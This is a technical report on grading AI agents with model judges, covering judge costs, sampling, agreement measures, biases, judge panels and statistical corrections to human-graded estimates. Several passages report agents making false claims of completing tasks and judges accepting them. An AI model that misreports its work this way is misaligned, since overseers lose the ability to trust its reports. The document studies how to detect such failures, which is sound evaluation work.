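Rosset and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could do the design work. They gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, the code for the Universal Verifier with its 2,000 lines of prompts removed, plus a statement of the design principles. The agent reached a kappa of around 0.55 in about a day, while the human expert had taken three weeks to reach about 0.7. Rosset and colleagues call this 70% of expert quality, though the ratio of the two kappas is closer to 80%. The agent mostly adjusted thresholds and wording to fix individual cases. It didn't find general rules like the expert's decision to separate minor faults from critical ones, which had produced large gains.

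When the agent started from the expert's finished prompts, it improved on them without raising the false-pass rate. Its most useful change was to show the rubric score to the model that decides the outcome. If the score was 95% or more, the model had to name a specific critical problem before it could fail the run. Part of the improvement may have been luck, though, because repeated runs of the same prompts produced kappas from 0.64 to 0.71. A team that tunes a judge should therefore run each version several times before deciding one is better.

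### Reading the transcript or checking the records

For some tasks, ordinary code can check the result. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, built programs that read the state of 33 desktop applications, such as the contents of a spreadsheet or the settings of a browser. People graded 120 finished runs, and the programs matched their verdict on 113. A model judge that read the action log and a selection of screenshots matched on 95. Many of the mistakes in these runs were too small to see on a screen. An agent might type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells, which looks almost right in a screenshot but is clearly wrong in the file.

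Coded checks have bugs too. In 450 trial runs, the code and a model evaluator disagreed on 159, and the code was at fault in 76 of those. An automated repair process fixed 68 of these. Before the repairs, the checks agreed with people 85.2% of the time, only six points more often than the judge did. The comparison also favours code because Wei and colleagues designed the tasks to be checkable. They left out 17 tasks that code couldn't fully verify, for example because it couldn't tell whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right two boxes.

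Sun and colleagues' judge combines the two methods. It chooses its own checks, such as looking at the screen, reading a file or querying a database, and uses each result to decide what to check next. In one phone task, the user asked for one video but the agent recorded three. Two simpler judges passed the run, but this judge checked the phone's media store and found the extra videos.

The judge may also abstain when it can't settle a requirement. On a set of phone tasks, it decided 82% of the runs, and 95.1% of those decisions were correct. It wrongly passed 7.7% of failed runs, half the rate of a simple judge that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot. Across three environments, it rejected about 80% of agents' false claims of completion. Access to stored data let it decide many more of the phone runs. When it could only look at the screen, it decided just 45% of them.

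Active checking helps less when a recording is the only evidence. On 1,019 human-graded recordings, Sun and colleagues' judge was right 87.2% of the time, compared with 87.0% for a single call to the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. On the 284 hardest recordings, the judge scored 70.4% and the single call 57.0%. But a single call to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 69.7% on those and 89.7% overall. A team that has only transcripts should try a stronger model before building an elaborate procedure.

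Sun and colleagues count an abstention as a failure, which is a cautious way to select training data. If the shop also counted abstentions as failures and its judge abstained on 18% of conversations, its reported success rate could not exceed 82%. The shop should instead have human reviewers grade these conversations, or at least report them separately rather than drop them.

Coded checks suit production tasks that leave a record with a predictable correct value, such as refunds, address changes, bookings, saved files and code changes that have tests. In the shop, refunds and account changes make up a fifth of the traffic but 270 of the 590 failures. The other 320 failures are wrong or unhelpful answers to questions, which a human reviewer or a model judge has to read.

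Checking even a refund requires reading the customer's messages. A benchmark's author defines the correct result for each task, but a real customer's request comes without one. Code can confirm that the shop refunded $35 for the kettle, but it can't detect that the customer meant the blender. The shop could have a model read the customer's messages and the order list, without the agent's actions, and write down the expected order and amount. Code would then compare these with the payment record. Anthropic's guide also allows several graders for one task, each with several checks. The checks should have read-only access to a copy of the records saved at a fixed time, because otherwise a later change by the customer could look like the agent's work.

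### What a judge costs

The cost of running a judge is

cost = conversations × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Suppose that the transcript, records, policy and rubric for an average shop conversation come to 10,000 tokens, and that the judge writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and verdict. At the late-2026 prices in Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*, one call per conversation costs:

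| Judge model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | One conversation | All 20,000 a week | 5% sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.0015 | $30 | $1.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.03 | $600 | $30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $0.06 | $1,200 | $60 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $0.12 | $2,400 | $120 |

Grading can usually wait a few hours, which lowers the bill. Anthropic charges half price for batches, and OpenAI discounts background requests for its GPT-6.2 models by 30% or 40%, depending on how long the customer will wait.

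A judge with several steps costs more because each step reads the conversation again. Five calls per conversation with Sonnet 5.5 would cost $3,000 a week at full price. Prompt caching, which stores text that several calls share, would cut this to about $1,580. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store the text for five minutes and, on this model, 5% of the normal price each time a later call reads it. Most of the remaining cost is the judge's output.

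Agents that operate a computer produce much longer transcripts. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a judge read each desktop run in full, including screenshots, in a single request. These requests averaged 144,566 input tokens. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, each run cost about 82 cents to judge, and the judge agreed with people on 94.1% of decisions about whether the agent had completed a subgoal. The much smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cost 5 cents per run and agreed on 91.2%. A second human reviewer agreed on 95.6%. Grading 20,000 such runs a week would cost about $16,400 with Sol and $1,000 with Luna.

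Both models were much worse than the human annotators at recognising when a subgoal was impossible. The annotators marked 15.3% of cases as infeasible, while Sol marked only 5.1%. A judge with this fault would blame agents for obstacles outside their control, so its process grades need more checking than its outcome grades.

Dollar figures like these go out of date within months. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut Luna's price by about 80% in July. GPT-6.2 Sol would now cost about 41 cents per run at the Sol test's token counts, half the test's cost per run. Token counts change more slowly, so a team should record those and recompute the cost when prices change.

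### Grading all traffic or a sample

If the shop's judge grades a random 1,000 of the week's 20,000 conversations, its pass rate will have a sampling margin of plus or minus 1.6 points. Grading all 20,000 with Sonnet 5.5 removes that margin for another $570 a week, but it doesn't reduce the judge's bias of about four points.

Running the judge several times on each conversation and taking the majority verdict would remove some of its random errors, but not the errors it makes every time.

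Full coverage is more useful for finding individual failures. The judge can catch 472 of the week's 590 failures if it reads everything, but a 5% sample would contain only about 24 of those. The shop might therefore grade every refund and a random 5% of everything else, 1,950 conversations in all, for less than $60 a week with Sonnet 5.5. If the judge is as accurate on refunds as it is overall, it would flag about 140 of them, and 96 of those would be real failures. That share, about two in three, is higher than the one in three across all traffic because refunds fail more often.

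## Where model judges disagree with people

The estimate that the judge would catch 96 of the week's 120 failed refunds assumes that the judge is as accurate on refunds as on other conversations. The shop can check this by having people grade some of the same conversations. When failures are rare, how often the judge and the people agree is an almost useless measure, though many teams report it.

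### Why one agreement figure misleads

The shop's judge catches four failures in five, but it makes 1,088 mistakes in 20,000 conversations, so it agrees with careful human grading only 94.6% of the time. A program that passed every conversation without reading it would agree 97% of the time.

| | Agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that passes everything | 97.05% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
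| The shop's judge | 94.6% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 0 for any grader whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, such as a coin toss, and 1 for a perfect grader. Unlike kappa, it doesn't fall merely because failures are rare.

The shop should report sensitivity and specificity separately, each with a confidence interval. The interval for specificity will be wide because specificity is measured only on failed conversations, and a random sample of 200 contains about six. If the judge catches five of the six, its specificity is 83%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 44% to 97%. Narrowing the interval to ten points either way takes about 60 failures, which means reading about 2,000 random conversations or 500 refund conversations.

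Each type of conversation needs its own pair of figures. A judge with an overall specificity of 0.80 could catch 90% of failed questions and 80% of failed account changes but only 53% of failed refunds. The overall figure would not show that the judge is weakest on refunds, where mistakes cost the most. If the shop reads 150 refunds and finds 18 failures, of which the judge caught 14, the interval for the share of failed refunds it catches is 55% to 91%. This is still wide, but it rules out a judge that misses most failed refunds.

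### What studies of agents have found

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 model judges with expert labels on 1,302 web agent transcripts. It scored the judges on precision, the share of passed runs that had actually succeeded. The best judge, which used GPT-4o and a text outline of the final web page, had a precision of 69.8% and passed 83.1% of the successful runs.

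Errors of this size can change a ranking. On one of the five sets of tasks, the experts passed 42.3% of the runs by an agent built on GPT-4o and 33.3% of those by an agent built on Qwen2.5-VL. The GPT-4o judge passed 50.0% and 52.6% respectively, which put the Qwen2.5-VL agent first.

The 70% figure doesn't carry over to other kinds of work, because precision depends on how often the agents succeed. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) reanalysed the test portion of these data, where the agents succeeded only 17% to 33% of the time. The same GPT-4o judge passed between 4.7% and 17.9% of failed runs, depending on the agent. In the shop, where 97% of conversations succeed, more than 99% of the judge's passes would be correct even at the highest of those rates. But only about one in eight of the conversations it failed would be a real failure.

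Long transcripts seem to be especially hard to judge. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three judges on the AgentRewardBench data. The judges correctly passed 84% to 88% of the successful runs in the shortest third of transcripts, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third, which included runs that hit the step limit. Length may not be the cause, since long runs also tend to involve harder tasks.

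Other studies only partly support this. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), judges' accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply beyond 32,000, where several did worse than chance. The drop was steepest for judges that compared two transcripts in one prompt. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found a fairly steady decline with length on three of its six datasets, and concluded that the effect depends on the material. The shop can test this easily because it has plenty of successes. A random sample of 200 contains about 194 successes. Split into thirds by length, that gives about 65 per group, enough to reveal a large fall in sensitivity.

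### What has improved

Newer judges do much better on some tasks. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested six judge designs with five models on 931 runs by phone agents, about half of them successful. The most accurate judge, a simple prompt that gave Gemini 3 Flash up to 48 screenshots, matched the human label 90.9% of the time. Pairs of human annotators agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences. The agents' success rates under this judge also had a rank correlation of 0.97 with their success rates under the human labels. Across all the judges, precision didn't predict how well a judge ranked the agents, but measures that count both false passes and false failures did.

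The step-by-step results from OSWorld-Pro show where a good judge still falls short. Wang and colleagues compared labels from GPT-5.6 Sol and from a second person with the annotators' labels for each step of desktop runs. They scored both out of 100, counting rare answers as heavily as common ones, so a judge can't do well by always giving the most common answer.

| Question about each step | Second person | GPT-5.6 Sol |
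|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal was the agent working on? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Did the step complete it? | 97.6 | 94.3 |
| Did the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Was the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |

More reasoning improved the judge's score on completion but not on feasibility, where it fell from 67.5 with no reasoning to 61.9 with the most. The judge did worst on the two questions where people agreed least, which suggests those questions are partly matters of opinion.

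Judges can still pass many failures when they can't see the result of an agent's work. In September 2026, Li gave three judges 250 software problems and the code changes that 35 agents had proposed, but no way to run the code. For the typical agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each passed about 66% of the changes that had failed the project's tests, and GPT-6 Sol passed 40%. Some of those tests may have been wrong. A separate model that saw the official fix disputed 23% of the failures that most judges had passed. Allowing for such errors lowered GPT-6 Sol's average false-pass rate only from 37% to 34%. The phone judges could see the finished screen, which may explain more of the gap between them and these judges than the choice of model.

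Li also tested four judges on 1,240 simulated customer-service conversations from τ-bench, the closest of these tests to the shop's work. GPT-5 mini passed 57% of the conversations in which the agent had failed. GPT-6 Sol passed only 7% of them, but it failed 79% of the conversations in which the agent had succeeded. Claude Opus 5.5 passed about a quarter of the agent's failures and failed about a quarter of its successes.

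GPT-6 Sol graded harshly partly because it applied a rule that the benchmark's official score ignores. The service desk's policy tells agents not to call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn, but the official score checks only the final database. One of the two agents broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in 32% of its rejections of that agent's successful work. A rubric that states which policy breaches make an interaction fail would remove this kind of disagreement.

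### Measures that diverge and measures that don't

A judge can match people on one question and be far off on another in the same conversation. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, had people and two models score 242 telecom and retail conversations with voice agents. These are the averages for telecom:

| Measure | People | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
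| Efficient use of turns | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Needed confirmations that the agent asked for | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Irreversible actions taken only after the user confirmed | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Goal reached despite a speech-recognition error | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Turns needed to recover from an error | 1.67 | 0.42 | 0.93 |

The judges' scores were close to people's on the first two measures in both industries. They diverged most on safety, although the gap was much smaller in retail (0.69 from people, 0.51 and 0.43 from the models). A higher safety score means a safer agent by Singh and colleagues' definition, so the judges were stricter than people, although the researchers describe people as stricter. Singh and colleagues suggest that the rubric was unclear about transfers to human staff, which the models sometimes treated as the safe choice and sometimes as a failure to finish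 the job.

The judges graded more generously than people did on reaching the goal after a speech error. The three human annotators also disagreed most on this measure, so their average is an unreliable standard for it. All these figures are averages over many conversations, and averages can match even when the individual grades don't.

The coded checks in public benchmarks can also be wrong. Dong and colleagues re-examined 150 recorded failures and found that the agent had actually succeeded in 10.7% of them. Including the broken tasks, 15.3% of the failing verdicts were wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In one case, the checker rejected an agent's correct list of five recommended books. The audit covered only recorded failures, so it can't show how often the checkers passed bad work. A team that tests its judge against a public benchmark should therefore have people read a sample of the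 disagreements before concluding that the judge is wrong.

### Testing a judge with paired transcripts

Most tests for bias use pairs of transcripts that differ in one respect. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses 100 correct runs from a simulated support desk and 300 copies, each with one planted fault, such as a refund without an eligibility check. Four of the six types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged.

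A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faults in those four types, but it flagged the correct originals just as often, because neither text showed the faults. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the flag rate on the originals from the flag rate on the faulty copies. This is Youden's J computed on matched pairs, and here it was zero. A small model with eight billion parameters flagged 99% of all the faults, but it also flagged every correct run.

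The shop could copy 50 good refund conversations, change the order number in each copy's refund call, and give the judge both versions. Planted faults are tidier than real ones, so this test can expose a blind spot but can't replace measuring specificity on real failures.

### Order of presentation

The order of two answers in the prompt can affect which one a model judge prefers. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that this effect is strongest when the answers are close in quality.

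*Reliability without Validity* (2026) showed 21 judges each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Leading models generally did better, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model in the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro, was off by 12.5 points.

The direction of a model judge's position bias can change with the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries of news articles, the same model mostly preferred the second. Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred the second summary even more strongly. Among the 908 pairs where the order affected its verdict, it chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 pairs, and whichever came first both times in one.

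Swapping the two answers and counting how often the verdict changes tests for position bias. The usual remedy, which *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) applies, is to judge every pair in both orders and count a win only when the two verdicts match. This cancels the advantage of either position, but it doubles the number of judgments and leaves a pair undecided whenever the verdicts differ. A judge that grades one conversation at a time, like the shop's, avoids the problem.

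### Preference for length

A judge may take a longer answer or list of actions as a sign of thorough work. Advani found that judges treated long and complex sequences of actions as evidence of success on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps where agents don't write closing messages. The best judge scored 0.54 at telling false claims of completion from true ones, where guessing would score 0.5.

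*Reliability without Validity* measures length bias as the correlation between the difference in answer length and the judge's verdict. This correlation can mislead because a longer answer is sometimes better. *BabelJudge* (2026) avoids this problem by adding useless steps to a correct transcript and counting how often the judge prefers the padded copy.

The shop could add three unnecessary order lookups and a longer farewell to failed conversations, then count how many verdicts change from fail to pass. If many do, the shop can tell the judge to ignore length or to cite a record for each criterion, then repeat the test. The bias toward padding is separate from the loss of accuracy on long transcripts. A judge could favour padding in short conversations and also wrongly fail long ones that went well.

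### Preference for the judge's own model family

Model judges may favour text written by the same model or a related one. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes one proposed explanation, that models prefer text they can easily predict. A model's own writing is predictable to it, so it could score that writing higher even when the quality is no better.

The evidence is mixed on whether model judges favor agents from their own model family. In the AgentRewardBench data, Li found that one Claude judge passed Claude's failed runs 5.7 points more often than other agents' failed runs on the same tasks, but a Llama judge passed Llama's failed runs 7.9 points less often. Most of Li's 14 comparisons of this kind showed no clear effect.

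In the customer-service results, Claude Opus 5.5 passed the Claude agent's failures 22.8 points more often than the GPT-4o agent's. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini also passed the Claude agent's failures more often, by 16.6 and 19.3 points, so most of the difference came from something in the transcripts. Favouritism could explain only the remaining gap of about four to six points, but a team that used Claude Opus 5.5 as its only judge could easily mistake the whole difference for favouritism.

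A team can test for this bias by having judges from two or three companies grade the same human-reviewed transcripts, then checking whether each judge is more lenient than the others towards agents built on models from its own family. If the old and new agents use models from different families, a judge from a third family is a sensible precaution. When both agents use the same model, as in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, the bias favours neither.

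### Confident claims of success

Advani found that an agent's confident closing message can lead a model judge to mark unfinished work as done. The agent's written reasoning can have the same effect. In one of Lù and colleagues' examples, a user asked an agent to buy a box of cereal, but the agent only put it in the cart. The judge wrote that the agent had "successfully identified and purchased" it.

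Li tested whether an agent's final message sways model judges in a randomised experiment on 2,100 code changes. The judges saw each change alone, with the agent's own final message, or with a message the same agent had written about another problem. Adding the agent's own message shifted the judges' pass rate for failed changes by between −1.5 and +0.6 percentage points. The 95% intervals rule out an average rise of more than about 3.5 points for any of the three judges.

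This doesn't necessarily contradict Advani's result. Two of Li's three judges were newer than Advani's, and all three were given the work itself. They also passed many bad changes even without a closing message, so adding one could change fewer verdicts from fail to pass. A team can run the same experiment on its own failed transcripts by removing the closing message from some copies and comparing the verdicts.

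Telling a model judge to check each step helps a lot. Mohammadi gave one model the full record but asked it only whether the reply was good. The model flagged runs with faults that left the reply unchanged 69 percentage points more often than the correct originals. When told to check every step, the same model flagged all of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. But it still missed most false promises in the reply itself, flagging them only 18 points more often than the correct originals. The shop's rubric should therefore also include a check that the records support each statement the agent makes to the customer.

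### Different verdicts on the same transcript

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a judge can pass a borderline transcript once and fail it the next time. When Li sent the same code changes to the same judges again, the verdicts matched 88% to 92% of the time. The providers may also have changed something between the two runs, which could explain some of the differences. A team can measure how often its own judge's verdicts change by grading 100 transcripts twice, preferably on different days.

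Settings that reduce randomness make verdicts more repeatable, but not more accurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models each score 300 answers three times. One gave the same score all three times for 97% of the answers, and the other for 92%. Their correlations with the average human score were only 0.28 and 0.34, although the nine human graders correlated with each other at 0.97 on average.

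Taking the majority of several runs helps only on transcripts that the judge usually gets right. If the judge is right 70% of the time on a transcript, the majority of three independent runs is right 78% of the time, but if it is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right 22% of the time. Ameur and colleagues point out that repeated calls can therefore increase the bias of the overall score. In Mohammadi's test, a majority of three runs caught 84% of the faults and a single run caught 86%.

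### Panels of judges

A panel of different models seems more promising, because one model might catch what another misses. Suppose the shop took the majority verdict of three judges, each with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. If their errors were independent, the panel's sensitivity would be 0.99 and its specificity 0.90. The measured success rate would then be 96.7%, close to the true 97.05%. If all three made the same mistakes, the measured rate would be 92.8%, the same as with one judge.

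Real panels fall between these extremes. The design effect used earlier for related conversations also gives the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

effective judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), ρ was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and using different model families, prompts or training seeds didn't eliminate the shared errors.

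The web-agent data look worse. Ameur and colleagues cite a dependence of 0.41 to 0.70 between judges, even among transcripts with the same true outcome and similar length. If these figures are read as correlations, three judges provide only as much information as 1.3 to 1.6 independent judges. Some of this dependence is unsurprising because two of the judges used the same underlying model.

A panel can still help when its members err in opposite directions. On the retail conversations in Li's customer-service test, GPT-6 Sol was too strict with one agent and misestimated the gap between the two agents by 27 points, while other judges were too lenient with that agent. Requiring three of the four judges to pass a conversation reduced the error to 0.5 points. The judges split two against two on 27% of all the conversations, and counting those ties as passes instead overstated the retail gap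 by 8.3 points. On code changes, where all three judges were too lenient, a majority vote did no better than a typical single judge.

Before paying for a panel of model judges, the shop should take conversations that human reviewers marked as failures and count how many every judge passed. A majority vote can't catch those failures. It helps to have a person review conversations the judges disagree on, but people should still review some of the ones they agree on.

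### Whether high agreement justifies replacing people

Supporters of replacing human reviewers with model judges can point to strong results. In *WorldBench* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual agents, three judges agreed with each other on 94.1% of the items checked, and each ranked the agents in the same order as the human reference. The best judge in the phone-agent study by Wang and colleagues matched the final human labels slightly more often than two annotators matched each other. Supporters argue that if a judge agrees with people about as well as people agree among themselves, a second human opinion adds little.

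Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, dispute that agreement with people is enough to validate a model judge. They distinguish reliability (getting the same result each time) from validity (measuring the right thing). Agreement with people shows validity only if the human grades are themselves valid, and researchers often collect those grades with vague or inconsistent instructions. The team also compared three papers that tested judges against the same human ratings of fluency in summaries. One paper gave its judge no definition of fluency, another wrote its own, and the rating scales differed from the one the human raters had used. The team warns that correlations can look artificially high when the human raters are unsure.

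Their examples come mostly from judging the quality of text, where people may reasonably disagree. Whether a refund went to the right order is a clearer question, which the records can help settle. Their objection also applies to human review, because vague instructions make people's grades unreliable too. It is a good reason to improve the rubric, but less of a reason to have people review every case.

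Li's three judges passed 40% to 66% of the typical agent's failed code changes, yet they put the 35 agents in roughly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79. A judge can therefore tell strong agents from weak ones and still be far too lenient to measure a success rate or find individual failures. The shop needs to measure its success rate and find individual failures, so a correct ranking would not be enough.

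When the judge and human reviewers have high agreement on both successes and failures, measured separately, the shop can reasonably have people read fewer conversations. Some human review is still needed, because agreement may fall when the agent, the judge or the customers' requests change, and without new human grades the shop would have no direct way to notice.

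## Correcting the judge's score with human grades

The shop's judge marks 7.2% of the week's conversations as failures, but the true failure rate is only 2.95%. The gap comes from the judge's two error rates. If the shop knew those rates, it could calculate the true figure from the judge's, but it has to estimate them from human grades. With a few hundred reviews the estimates are rough, and some ways of using them give a worse answer than relying on the human grades alone.

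### Working back from the judge's errors

Call the true failure rate f, and the share of conversations that the judge fails g. The judge's failing verdicts include the failures it catches and the successes it wrongly fails:

g = f × specificity + (1 − f) × (1 − sensitivity)

For the shop, this is 0.0295 × 0.80 + 0.9705 × 0.05 = 0.0721. Solving for f gives

f = (g − (1 − sensitivity)) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

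The numerator subtracts the 5% of conversations that the judge would fail even if the agent never made a mistake. The denominator is Youden's J, here 0.75, because each extra percentage point of real failures raises the judge's figure by only 0.75 points. The true rate is therefore (0.0721 − 0.05) ÷ 0.75 = 0.0295.

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Papers about model judges usually write it for the success rate θ, with p as the share that the judge passes:

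θ = (p + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction is exact when the error rates are exact, and it goes wrong quickly when they aren't:

| Estimated sensitivity | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.92 | −1.1% |
| 0.93 | 0.3% |
| 0.95 | 2.95% |
| 0.97 | 5.5% |

An error of two percentage points in the estimated sensitivity makes a mediocre agent look nearly perfect or doubles its estimated failure rate. Errors in specificity matter far less because sensitivity applies to 97% of the conversations. Estimating specificity at 0.70 instead of 0.80 gives a failure rate of 3.4%, and estimating it at 0.90 gives 2.6%.

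Errors of two points are also common. A random sample of 400 conversations contains about 388 successes, enough to estimate the sensitivity to within 2.2 points either way. A sample of 400 reviews could therefore produce any row of the table except the first.

The correction is less reliable when the judge is weak, because the formula divides by J. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured one judge, Mistral Large, on answers by the small model Gemma 3 12B. J was 0.40 for mathematics questions but only 0.09 for biology, with an interval that included zero. No correction of this type can make the biology score reliable, because the data can't rule out that the judge's verdicts there carry no information.

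### The interval around a corrected rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a 95% confidence interval for the corrected success rate:

θ + d ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here n is the number of conversations the judge graded. The specificity q₀ comes from m₀ conversations that people graded as failures, and the sensitivity q₁ from m₁ that they graded as successes. The three terms under the root are the uncertainty in the judge's pass rate, specificity and sensitivity. To make the interval work in small samples, Lee and colleagues first add one pass and one fail to each human-graded group, and about two of each to the judge's totals. The small shift d is 2 × 1.96² × (θq₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ − (1 − θ)q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀). Any limit below 0 is set to 0, and any limit above 1 is set to 1.

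Suppose the shop's reviewers read 400 random conversations. They find 388 successes, of which the judge passed 369, and 12 failures, of which the judge failed 10. The Rogan–Gladen estimate of the failure rate is 2.95%, which happens to be exactly right, but its interval runs from 0% to 6.1%. The Wilson interval from the human reviews alone, with 12 failures in 400, runs from 1.7% to 5.2%. The estimate that uses the judge's 20,000 verdicts is therefore less precise than the one from the human reviews alone.

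About 90% of that uncertainty comes from the sensitivity. If the shop knew both error rates exactly, the standard error would be about 0.24 points; with 400 reviews to estimate them, it is about 1.5. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference the oracle gap. The paper studies the related question of whether a failure rate is below a limit set by the team, and converts that limit into a rate of failing verdicts from the judge. In the shop's sample, a limit of 5% true failures corresponds to 8.8% failing verdicts. After subtracting a margin for the uncertainty in the error rates, the judge would have to fail less than 6.9% of conversations for the agent to qualify. The judge fails 7.2%, so the agent doesn't qualify, although an ordinary test of the 400 human grades alone would narrowly pass it.

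The number of human labels needed depends on the judge and the agent. Lee and colleagues say about 200 are enough for an interval shorter than 0.1, or ten percentage points, when the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 and passes 30% of the answers. But their printed formula gives an interval of about 0.13 for 200 labels split evenly between successes and failures, and the interval drops below 0.1 only at about 370 labels, so they may mean 200 of each. An interval ten points wide is of little use when the agent's failure rate is only 3%.

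Splitting the human labels unevenly between successes and failures can shorten the interval. For the shop's judge, Lee and colleagues' rule would split 400 labels into about 54 failures and 346 successes. But reviewers have to read a conversation to know whether it failed, and finding 54 failures in a random sample would take about 1,830 reviews.

They also work out when the corrected judge beats human grading with the same number of labels. In the most favourable case, where the agent succeeds half the time, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 0.854 on both. At the shop's success rate, it would need about 0.974. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models answered better, and none was good enough. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

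*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for eight models grading each other's exam answers. Only 6 of the 56 pairings reduced the number of human labels needed on the text benchmark MMLU-Pro, and none did on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. These results generously assume that labellers could pick the best mix of right and wrong answers without extra work. High raw agreement did not guarantee savings. Claude Sonnet 5 graded 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would still have required four times as many human labels as human grading alone.

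With very few reviews, the corrected figure can be further from the truth than the raw one. Fiedler cites a similar 2003 warning from epidemiology. The shop's raw failure rate is 4.3 points too high, and with about 50 reviews, the Rogan–Gladen estimate typically has an error of that size. Samples that small often contain no failures, which makes it impossible to calculate the specificity.

### Correcting the average difference

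Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take a simpler route that needs no error rates. Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, starts from the judge's average over all the traffic and adds the average difference between human and judge in the reviewed sample:

θ = (judge's pass rate, all traffic) + (human pass rate − judge's pass rate, reviewed sample)

In the shop's 400 reviewed conversations, people passed 97.0% and the judge passed 92.75% (371). Over the whole week, the judge passed 92.79%. The corrected estimate of the pass rate is 92.79 + (97.0 − 92.75) = 97.04%, which gives a failure rate of 2.96%. If the reviewed conversations are a random sample of the traffic, this estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because any bias appears equally in both of the judge's pass rates and cancels.

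Its precision is another matter. When the judge has graded everything, the standard error is

SE = √( Var(Y − F) ÷ n )

where Y is the human grade and F the judge's verdict, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and n is now the number of human reviews. For the shop this comes to 1.15 points, and human grades alone give 0.85. The agent fails 590 times a week, but the judge makes 1,088 mistakes, so the difference between judge and human varies more from one conversation to the next than the human grade does. When failures are rare, untuned PPI is worth using only if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the agent.

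*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by choosing how far to trust the judge:

θ = (human pass rate, sample) + λ × (judge's pass rate, all traffic − judge's pass rate, sample)

With λ = 0 this is human grading alone, and with λ = 1 it is ordinary PPI. The value with the smallest error is

λ = Cov(Y, F) ÷ ((1 + n/N) × Var(F))

where N is the number of conversations graded only by the judge. For the shop, n/N is tiny and λ is about 0.32. This number has a plain meaning. Of the conversations that the judge passes, 99.4% are successes, and of those it fails, 67.3% still are. A passing verdict therefore raises the chance of success by 32 points, and ordinary PPI treats it as if it raised the chance by 100. With the right λ, the standard error falls to 0.74 points.

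The methods differ in how much an unlucky sample shifts their estimates. Suppose that, by ordinary luck, the 400 reviewed conversations included 24 false fails instead of 19, with everything else the same. The Rogan–Gladen estimate of the failure rate would drop to 1.3% and the PPI estimate to 1.7%, while tuned PPI would give 2.6%. Human grades alone would still give 3.0%.

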